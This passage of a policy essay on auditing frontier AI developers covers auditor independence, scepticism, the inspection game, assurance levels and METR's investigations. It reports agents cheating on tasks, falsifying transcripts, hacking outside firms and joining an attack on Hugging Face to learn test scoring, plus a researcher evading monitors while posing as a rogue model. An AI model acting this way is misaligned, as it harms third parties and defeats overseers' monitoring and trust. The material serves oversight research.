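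The bill lets officials raise the thresholds for the exemption but not lower them. If training becomes cheaper, a developer could build a dangerous model without spending enough to need an audit, and only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover it.

### Government inspectors or licensed firms

A government inspector has no client to lose and can use legal powers that legislatures are reluctant to give private firms. People who dislike how officials use those powers can complain to their representatives or go to court. The main difficulty is recruiting specialists on government pay. The PCAOB, which oversees financial auditors, could be a model because it has public powers but sits outside the civil service pay scales. A hundred AI inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, less than a third of the PCAOB's budget.

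Private auditing firms can hire faster than a government body and may try different methods, so one firm might find a danger that another missed. A single government body could repeat the same mistake at every developer. But private firms may compete by being lenient, and a government that relies on them can lose the ability to judge their work, as the FAA did with Boeing.

The British and US government institutes have already found faults in frontier models. This counts against one of Trump's defenses of self-policing, reported by Duball, that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. The institutes can test only with the developers' consent, so their main weakness is a lack of authority rather than skill.

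Private firms should probably do most of the examining, while a public body keeps the power to order corrections or stop a release. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this, because an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary, who decides what to do. The bill's main flaw is that it lets developers choose their IVO. The public body should instead assign firms to developers and repeat some of the firms' work, as in the Gujarat experiment.

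Repeating the work would not take a large staff. If ten developers each received two IVO reports a year, and the public body checked a fifth of them, it would carry out four checks. If each check took ten specialists three months, the body would need the equivalent of ten full-time people. The bill already lets the government order a second assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, but it does not require a different firm, or the government itself, to carry it out.

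## How far auditors should distrust developers

An auditor who can demand a developer's test logs still has to decide how far to trust them. Complete trust would make the audit pointless, but an auditor who trusted nothing would have to repeat every test the company had ever run. Financial auditors have argued for decades about how much to trust the companies they audit, and their international rules will soon require slightly more skepticism.

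### Trust, neutrality and presumptive doubt

A trusting auditor accepts a company's records and explanations unless something looks wrong. A neutral auditor assumes neither honesty nor dishonesty and goes by the evidence. *Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Quadackers, Groot and Wright, 2014) contrasts neutrality with presumptive doubt, in which the auditor assumes some dishonesty by managers unless the evidence indicates otherwise.

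Official auditing standards are neutral about whether managers are honest. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards most countries use, defines professional scepticism as a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence. The PCAOB is more explicit. It tells American auditors not to assume "that management is honest or dishonest" and not to be satisfied with evidence that is "less than persuasive". A neutral auditor should therefore reject a badly supported claim even from managers who seem honest.

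In practice, the rules have tended towards trust. A sentence in the IAASB's fraud standard let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The board has removed it for accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) explains that the board also removed a reference to the auditor's past experience of the managers' honesty because it wants auditors to approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes".

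Accounting firms mostly objected to removing the sentence about documents because they feared they would have more to check. Regulators wanted the board to delete the same idea from its general auditing standard too, but the board left that for a later project. Some people also asked for a "suspicious mindset". The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) records that the board refused because it did not want to blur the difference between an ordinary audit and a forensic one, which investigates suspected fraud.

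In 2000, an expert panel proposed a compromise for American auditors. Auditors would stay neutral about managers' honesty for most of the audit but add a phase in which they assumed that managers might be lying, colluding or forging documents. In that phase they would make surprise visits, test accounts that usually seemed safe, and not rely on the company's internal auditors. The panel thought that treating the whole audit as a fraud investigation would cost too much and take up too much of managers' time. An auditor of an AI developer could use a similar phase for the few claims that matter most, such as the claim that the developer has reported all its dangerous-capability tests.

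### What changes in practice

| | Trust | Neutral scepticism | Presumptive doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data | The developer's reported results | The developer's results, compared with its raw logs | The auditor's own tests, plus logs copied directly from the developer's systems |
| Who picks the sample | The developer | The auditor, from the developer's list | The auditor, after checking that the list is complete |
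| Visits | By appointment | Mostly by appointment | Often unannounced |
| If the evidence is unclear | The claim stands | The auditor reports that it could not confirm the claim | The auditor treats the claim as false until the developer proves it |

Suppose a developer says that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. A trusting auditor reads the test report and checks the arithmetic. A neutral auditor picks 200 of the logged tests and rescores the answers. A distrustful auditor writes new attacks, tries them without warning on the version customers use, and checks whether any test runs are missing from the log.

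Brundage and colleagues build these differences into a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer. They say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors can therefore start by doubting a developer's claims today, but they cannot yet verify enough to remove that doubt completely.

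### The inspection game

The auditor's stance also affects how developers behave. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, a model in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a safeguard, perhaps because it could release a model sooner. If the auditor catches it, the developer loses $1 billion in fines, lawsuits and lost sales. An audit detects half of violations. If the auditor examines a share *a* of cases, skipping the safeguard costs the developer an average of:

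*a* × 0.5 × $1 billion = *a* × $500 million

This equals the $100 million gain when *a* is 20%, so auditing one case in five, or very slightly more, is enough to deter the developer.

A $3 million fine, the highest in the Illinois law, would not be enough by itself to deter violations at any audit rate. Even if the auditor examined every case, the average fine for a violation would be $1.5 million. Auditing every case would deter violations only if the total loss from being caught exceeded $200 million.

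So far the auditor has followed a fixed rule. The result changes if it decides for itself whether each audit is worthwhile. Suppose an audit costs $2 million, and catching a violation is worth $40 million to the auditor, perhaps through a better reputation and a bigger budget. If a share *v* of developers commit violations, an audit is worth an average of *v* × 0.5 × $40 million, or *v* × $20 million. This covers the cost only if *v* is at least 10%.

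If no developer skipped the safeguard, the auditor would save money by not auditing, and developers would then start skipping it. If most developers skipped it, the auditor would examine everyone, and developers would stop skipping it. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is that developers skip the safeguard in 10% of cases and the auditor examines 20% of cases.

In this equilibrium, a heavier penalty doesn't reduce violations. If being caught cost $2 billion, auditing 10% of cases would be enough to deter developers, so the auditor would do half as many audits and the violation rate would stay at 10%. Cheaper or better audits would reduce violations. The rate would fall to 5% if each audit cost $1 million, or to 6.25% if audits instead caught 80% of violations.

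A legal duty to audit at a fixed rate changes the result because the auditor can no longer cut back when developers behave well. If the law requires the auditor to examine 25% of cases, skipping the safeguard costs a developer $125 million on average, so in the model no developer skips it. Out of 100 cases, the auditor examines 25 for $50 million and finds no violations. Without the duty, the auditor would examine 20 cases for $40 million and catch about one of ten violations, so the duty prevents all ten for an extra $10 million.

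Twenty-five audits that find no violations look like a waste of money, so a legislature may be tempted to cut the audit budget. Similarly, the US nuclear regulator plans fewer inspections partly because it thinks the industry's safety culture is strong. The audit rate should therefore be set by law so that an agency cannot quietly reduce it.

Real developers are less calculating than the ones in the model. They may misjudge the odds of being caught, or ignore those odds because they care so much about beating a rival. The model also covers only deliberate violations, and no audit rate can deter a developer from a fault it doesn't know about. But the model does show that auditors can check developers without having a low opinion of them. Even without the legal duty, 90% of the developers in the model keep the safeguard, many because somebody might check.

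### Whether sceptical auditors do better work

In an experiment with professional auditors, *Fraud risk assessments and auditors’ professional skepticism* found that those who started from a low assessment of fraud risk were less sceptical than those who had no information about the risk. A moderate or high assessment made auditors more sceptical overall, but not the senior ones, who were also generally less sceptical than junior staff. An AI developer's reputation for caring about safety could make its auditors less sceptical too, so they should not start from a summary of its good record.

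Quadackers and colleagues found that auditors' general distrust of other people predicted sceptical judgments better than a neutral questioning attitude did, especially where a client's controls were weak. This doesn't prove that distrustful auditors are more often right, because a more sceptical judgment can still be wrong.

Audit firms can also discourage scepticism without meaning to. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019) found that evaluators rewarded staff whose justified suspicions uncovered a misstatement but penalised those whose equally justified suspicions did not. The researchers tried to reduce this effect and failed. Staff treated this way will learn to pursue a suspicion only when they are fairly sure of being right. A body overseeing AI auditors should judge them by what they checked and how well, which back-checks can show,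 rather than by how many faults they found.

The evidence is mixed on whether auditors become too trusting after years with the same client. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) studied American companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors had failed to give a warning more often in their early years with a client than later. New auditors may not know enough to see trouble coming. Carey and Simnett (2006) studied individual partners in Australia rather than whole firms, and found that those who had spent a long time with a client were less likely to warn that it might fail. Both findings could be true if firms gain useful knowledge over time while individuals become too comfortable. The factory audits described earlier are consistent with individuals becoming too comfortable, since teams reported fewer violations when a member had visited before.

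Replacing the auditor may also matter less if the auditor is already sceptical. *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers* (Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants judged whether managers' statements might be honest and others whether they might be dishonest. Compulsory rotation improved the work of the participants looking for honesty, but made those looking for dishonesty put in less effort. According to the Isenberg School of Management, the researchers advise newly rotated auditors to try to disprove managers' claims rather than verify them. They published a one-page correction to the paper in 2024.

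Rotation can also lead auditors to make less effort in their last year with a client. Winn found this among experienced auditors in an experiment reported in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, though the effect was smaller when the risk of a PCAOB inspection was high. If AI auditors served a single three-year term, the overseer should therefore back-check more of their work in the third year.

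### What suspicion costs

A suspicious auditor may learn less from the people it questions. *Auditor Skepticism and Client Ill Will* (Eutsler, Holderness and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with people who had dealt with outside auditors at work. In the first, with 137 participants, a very sceptical auditor caused ill will, which made participants provide less evidence and become more likely to recommend changing auditors. Flattering participants beforehand reduced the ill will, but flattery is an awkward remedy for an auditor who is supposed to be independent.

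The second experiment, with 183 participants, also produced this ill will, but less when participants knew that the evidence did not support their company's position. People seem to resent suspicion most when they think they have nothing to hide, so the most honest developers could be the most offended. The participants were imagining an audit, and real employees with jobs and shares at stake might react more strongly or more carefully.

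A developer that cannot choose its auditor has no way to dismiss one for being suspicious, but its staff can still stop volunteering information. An auditor can demand every document about a model and never learn that an engineer saw it behave oddly, because nobody wrote it down. A company that expects the auditor to use everything against it will also send questions to its lawyers, who will answer only what the auditor asked. Managers may also tell staff to put less in writing, which would make the next audit harder.

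Suspicion also produces false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 developers have skipped a safeguard, and an audit catches half of them but wrongly accuses 5% of the rest. That audit would make about five correct accusations and four or five wrong ones. A more suspicious auditor might catch eight of the 10, but if it also accused 20% of the honest developers, 18 of its 26 accusations would be wrong. Developers would then have good reason to dismiss its reports, including the correct ones.

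A second check before publication would remove many of the false alarms. If another team with the same error rates examined the 26 cases independently, it would confirm about six of the eight real violations and fewer than four of the 18 false ones. The teams would have to use different methods, though, or they might make the same mistakes.

Auditors have biases of their own. Someone who became well known by criticising AI companies has a reason to find faults in them, and someone who believes AI is close to causing a catastrophe may read an ambiguous result as proof. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider their own potential bias as well as the managers'. The IAASB's new fraud standard is narrower, forbidding auditors to favour evidence that supports managers or to avoid evidence that contradicts them. Both are forms of leniency, and an AI standard should also forbid bias against the developer.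 As a further safeguard, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the developer a formal chance to correct factual errors in the report without letting it influence the conclusions.

### Where to direct suspicion

In a second experiment in Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) worked with the environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly, although the inspection game suggests that more inspections mean fewer violations.

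Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections, which were assigned at random, went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half of them received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators. Using a model fitted to the experiment, they estimated that inspections the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

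In the game, a violator who is caught always suffers a large loss. In Gujarat, the regulator rarely punished small violations severely, so those violators had little to fear from an extra inspection. The experiment is therefore evidence against spreading inspections evenly when penalties are weak, but not against inspections in general.

Frontier AI has so few developers that an auditor could visit all of them every year. It would mainly have to choose which models, hazards and teams to examine closely, and it should focus on those where it has seen warning signs. But Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI auditor would know even less at first. If it followed only its suspicions, it would never discover that they were wrong, and developers could learn which areas it ignored.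 It should choose some of its checks at random, perhaps a fifth, and use the results to improve how it targets the rest.

### Starting with cooperation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start by trusting a company and using persuasion, get tougher if it does not cooperate, and relax again if it does. They drew the available responses as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because most cases should end there. Above it come warnings, civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation.

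The argument for starting with persuasion and escalating to punishment is that companies have mixed motives, and the regulator cannot tell in advance which will guide a company's behavior. If it punishes a company that was trying to comply, the company may become resentful and start looking for loopholes. If it only ever persuades, a company that cares mainly about profit will take advantage. Escalation deals with both kinds of company, but the early steps work only if the company believes the regulator will use the later ones.

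There is some evidence that an inspector's manner affects compliance. In Makkai and Braithwaite's (1994) study of Australian nursing homes, compliance tended to improve after inspectors disapproved clearly of faults but treated managers with respect. It got worse when inspectors humiliated managers or were simply tolerant. The inspectors were not assigned at random, so other differences between the homes could explain part of this.

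Starting with cooperation has two weaknesses for AI. A regulator can respond only to violations it knows about, so it could go on cooperating indefinitely with a developer that hides them well. Some harms could also be so large that there would be no second chance. If a developer deleted its test logs before releasing a model able to help with a biological attack, the regulator should not start with cooperation.

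Both problems shrink if a developer's cooperation affects how the auditor responds to a fault but not whether the auditor checks for one. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer left three failed tests out of a safety report. If the developer has a plausible explanation, it could correct the report and accept a larger sample next time. If it happens again, the developer could face a fine and unannounced checks. Altering the logs should lead directly to a halt on the release. The FRONTIER Act lacks some of these middle steps, since it includes no clear power to order corrections.

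Regular friendly contact can also lead to capture. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to see everything the regulator sees and to take part in its negotiations with companies. Giving such groups full access to AI developers' secrets would be risky, but a few outside experts with security clearance could review the auditor's decisions to be lenient.

### Doubting evidence without accusing people

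An auditor who refuses to accept a developer's claim need not suspect the developer of dishonesty. A safety report can be wrong because somebody wrote a bad test or read the results too hopefully. It can also be wrong because the model recognised the test and behaved differently, which honest staff may not know.

AI auditors should therefore be neutral about people and start from presumptive doubt about important claims. This takes more work than being neutral about both, since the auditor relies less on the company's own checks and tests more, but it avoids much of the ill will. Eutsler and colleagues attribute ill will to clients meeting more scepticism than they expected. An auditor can reduce the surprise by announcing in advance that it repeats a tenth of the important tests at every developer, without saying which ones. Managers are also less likely to take a check personally when every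 rival gets the same one.

Penetration testers already work this way. Before attacking a company's network, they agree with the company which systems they may attack and whom to call if something breaks. They assume every defence might fail and try to get past it, sometimes by tricking employees into giving up a password. Afterwards they show the company how they got in, and they may return to test the repair. They can be friendly because the company wants to find the weakness before a criminal does, and because a broken defence does not mean anybody lied.

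An AI auditor can copy most of this, including the explanation of each attack and the return visit. But while a penetration tester's customer sets the limits of the test, an AI developer should not, because it could exclude the systems it is most worried about. Some developers will be hiding something. If a log appears to have been altered, the auditor should preserve a copy and refer the matter to an investigator with legal powers, who can ask who altered it. The audit team can then keep working with the engineers, most of whom probably had nothing to do with it.

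## How an audit of an AI developer is carried out

When Brundage and colleagues proposed frontier auditing in January 2026, nobody was doing it in full. Outsiders have since carried out several examinations that include most of the steps. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, did many of these examinations. It has been careful about the word "audit", and wrote in an older post that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything. Its experience is still a good guide to the problems an official auditor will face.

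### Choosing a level of assurance

The auditor first has to decide how certain the conclusions need to be, because more certainty takes more time, money and access. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in what the auditor still takes on trust:

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | Now |
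| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, sample logs, decision and incident records, staff from several teams | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, system, process and decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
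| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including hardware and short-notice inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are very uncertain, and the dates, which Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026, depend on early investment.

At level 1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and obvious gaps in the paperwork, but will miss a system the company doesn't mention. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud. Level 3 would catch most concealment, and someone other than the developer would have to pay for it. Level 4 is for cases where the stakes are as high as those of an arms treaty,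 such as checking that American and Chinese developers were keeping to a safety agreement.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 now as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 2 is cheap by the industry's standards. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits of developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a developer at that minimum, a $1 million audit would equal about 0.3% of a year's AI spending.

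Real examinations do not always fit one level of assurance. When METR investigated an incident at OpenAI in 2026, it interviewed staff and read more than a thousand internal records, which resembles level 2. But it had only six days on site, and OpenAI chose the period METR could examine. An audit report should therefore give a level for each conclusion, so that readers can tell how much the auditor took on trust.

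### Fixing the scope and the criteria

The main choice about scope is whether to examine one model or the whole company. Brundage and colleagues favour the whole company, because even an accurate assessment of one model can miss other dangers. A developer's best-known product may have good safeguards while its own staff use a more capable model with fewer. A model can also become riskier after the audit if the developer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Even if the product is secure, thieves could copy the model from a badly protected research server.

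An auditor who has tested only one chatbot doesn't have enough evidence to praise the company's safety practices as a whole. To check that the audit's scope is wide enough, the auditor can ask for a list of every model, including unreleased ones, and compare it with records of computing power. If the listed models account for 85% of the computing power the company used last year, the auditor should find out whether the rest went to failed experiments or to a model missing from the list. At the lower levels, though, the auditor would probably have to trust the computing records without verifying them.

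The auditor also needs criteria for judging the evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks outsiders should focus on producing new evidence instead of verifying these claims.

Even without an agreed standard, an auditor can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI speeding up AI research, and found that that part did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a staff survey that METR thought was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

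When the evidence is close to a company's own threshold, the company and its auditor can honestly disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The criteria should therefore specify in advance how to measure the risk, how to treat uncertainty and who decides.

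### Getting access without leaking secrets

The simplest form of secure access is on-site reading, in which the auditor works at the company's office on a company computer and takes nothing away. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest using a "clean team", as companies do in mergers. This is a small group that reads confidential documents but takes no part in decisions that the information could influence. For tests, the auditor can use a restricted computing environment that stops the auditor and the company from copying each other's material.

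Developers have good reason to worry about an auditor's security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case. To limit what a leak could reveal, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codename.

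In a common failure, the auditor gets access that looks deep but covers only what the company has selected. Possible signs of this are documents that refer to missing ones and simple follow-up requests that take weeks. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

#### AVERI's pilot with Google DeepMind

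In an outside test, usually either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer, which could train a model on them, or the developer sends its model to the evaluator, which could leak it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and its partners avoided both risks in a pilot they reported in August 2026.

They used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose hardware can prove which program it is running. After both sides approved the program, the encrypted questions and the model went into the enclave. Only AVERI, which worked unpaid, could decrypt and grade the answers from its test. According to MINT Research, AVERI's test drew on unused questions from AILuminate, a suite of safety tests, while Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about content that would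 be harmful in Singapore.

AVERI's results stayed confidential. The pilot was an evaluation rather than an audit, because AVERI tested one small model and did not examine how Google decides what to release. The enclave ran on Google's own cloud service, so a sceptic would want an outside expert to check the proof produced by the hardware. Hiding the questions also does not stop a model from recognising a test and behaving differently.

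### Planning the tests

The auditor can repeat the company's tests or write new ones. Repeating them is a quick way to catch an invented or selectively reported result, but it also repeats any flaw in their design. New tests take longer and can have flaws of their own. A good plan includes both and defines which results would count as a failure before the tests begin.

A test can underestimate a model if the tester gives it poor instructions or too little time. If the score keeps rising as testers put in more effort, they have not found the model's limit and should either continue or report the score as a minimum. A test can also overestimate a model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that some AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, cheated on long tasks that they seemed to have completed. Someone therefore has to check what the agent did as well as its score.

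METR's researchers reported in November 2026 that models' abilities in AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). An auditor can read the reasoning a model writes out as it works to see what it is trying to do. In the first half of 2026, METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. An auditor would have to check that this is still true of each new model.

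Training can also make test results misleading. Cotra warns that it is hard to know whether a model that does well on alignment tests has merely learned to game them.

An auditor can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, or look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately performing below its ability. Neither method is conclusive. For the most capable models, an honest auditor will often have to report that it found no hidden behaviour but could not rule it out.

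A test can also cause the harm it is supposed to measure, as when AI agents hacked outside companies during developers' tests in 2026. An auditor therefore has to contain its own tests and check afterwards that the containment worked. In August, METR said that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Examining the models and the organisation

Test scores measure what a model can do, but the danger also depends on how the company uses the model and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved. METR examined all three for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It asked whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running without people's knowledge or permission.

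METR did the assessment in February and March. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. METR took no payment for this work, although developers have given it free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

The evidence on what agents could do included six sets of standard test tasks and eight open-ended challenges. METR also studied past incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his planning notes, and a model would have to do much of that planning in reasoning the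 company can read. He also found that the models of the time were too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

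Some of the evidence came from the companies' own statements. They said, for example, that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable, which an outsider would find hard to check. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR found that monitoring systems varied in quality, but its summary does not name the weakest, so a customer could not use it to choose between developers.

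Auditors often check that a procedure exists without checking that people follow it. The certifiers of chemical plants made the same mistake. An AI auditor can avoid it by picking a recent release and using dated records to work out who saw the test results, when they saw them and what they changed. If managers had fixed the release date before the tests finished and nobody seriously considered moving it, the safety review probably had little influence.

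### Interviewing staff

Interviews can show how people made a decision when the documents record only the result. The auditor can also ask for written answers, which are precise but may come from a lawyer. Staff may be franker in conversation, but they can misremember. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR used existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, a combination that lets an auditor compare the three sources.

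Auditors can easily end up talking to the people who wrote the safety policy instead of those who have to follow it. One sign is that everyone describes the procedure in similar words and nobody remembers an exception. Asking about particular events works better than asking about the procedure. For example, an auditor can ask when the person last disagreed with a release decision and what happened next. The auditor should put the same question to two people separately, then look for a record that could show either answer to be wrong.

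### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI invited METR to investigate while its own staff were still investigating.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI did not pay for the work but gave the investigators free use of its models, and they used about $400,000 worth. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

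For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a much larger one for the third visit. To test the larger set's coverage, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

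A sample of 100 can support this kind of claim, because if 3% of the messages had no matching transcript, the chance of finding none of them in the sample would be about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). But the check started from the messages OpenAI had collected, so it could not detect any that were missing. METR found that the agents had also communicated elsewhere, though probably not much.

#### False records and unreliable helpers

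Agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, easily spotted cases, but could not rule out better forgeries. An auditor should therefore not treat a log as proof if the system under investigation could have changed it. Copying logs elsewhere as events happen would protect them from both agents and managers. Auditors should also compare logs with records kept by others. In this case, Hugging Face's own records of the attack could provide an independent check, as a bank's letter does in an audit of accounts.

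The investigators could not read all the transcripts, because many contained millions of words or parts of words. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR says it could not have done a similar investigation without AI in the time it had, but it is less confident in the results than it would be for a simpler incident.

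GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that METR would have noticed. Repeating the most important parts of the analysis with another developer's model would reduce this risk, though OpenAI might object to a rival's model reading its transcripts.

#### Were OpenAI's terms too restrictive?

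There is a good case that the scope of METR's investigation was too narrow. OpenAI chose the dates for the investigation and excluded earlier incidents during training, its own handling of the attack and a later breach of its own systems. Leaving out the later breach also weakened the findings about the attack itself, because the breach may have let agents alter the records METR was using, and METR had no transcripts from those days to check whether they had.

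OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase others.

OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after a visit planned for two days, gave them more data when they asked, and let them describe the terms publicly. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it, and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. But METR also says it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

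METR now proposes broader investigations. It wants developers to help it find out whether training is suppressing evidence of behaviour worse than that seen in the known incidents, and whether internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught. It also wants to measure how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI.

Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that companies can learn from each other's safety work and outside scientists can judge the investigators. She accepts that some secrecy and gaps are unavoidable. The Hugging Face report, for example, did not include the instructions METR gave its AI analysts.

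### Corrections, redactions and the report

A company that reviews an audit report before publication to correct factual errors and point out real secrets may also soften the report's criticism. OpenAI gave METR feedback on matters such as emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. An auditor should keep its first draft and a record of every later change and the reason for it, so that an overseer can see whether the company influenced the conclusions.

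The terms of an audit can differ greatly even at one company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

That October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require some redactions.

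Redactions can leave the public with a conclusion it cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was a high-access study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was at least free to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

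In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report. He wants Congress to obtain the full version. Routine audits should not depend on Congress taking an interest, so a public body or a second auditor should always be able to read the redacted evidence and check that it supports the conclusion.

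A company can also sound more certain in public than in private. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research by a large amount, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's internal central estimate was just under two, and that it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 using one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have told readers more. Auditors should compare public claims with the private versions and report differences in confidence as well as in fact.

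### Repeating the audit

An audit can go out of date quickly. METR examined models for the Frontier Risk Report in February and March and published its conclusions in May. By July, the attack on Hugging Face had given it new evidence of what agents would do. METR carried out a second round of assessments between August and October.

The auditor must either examine each model at its release or examine the whole company at regular intervals. METR thinks regular assessments are much more promising for finding misaligned behaviour. They can cover models that staff use internally before customers get them, or that the company never sells. A serious incident should also trigger an extra assessment.

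A company may keep citing an old audit after it has changed the model. To catch this, Brundage and colleagues suggest developing statistical signatures that show whether the audited model is the one in use. A signature would not reveal every change to the surrounding software, such as a looser filter, so the auditor would need to monitor that software too.

### Finding enough auditors

Few people have the skills to audit an AI developer. If ten developers each needed a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, the audits would require 60 specialists, plus others to check their work.

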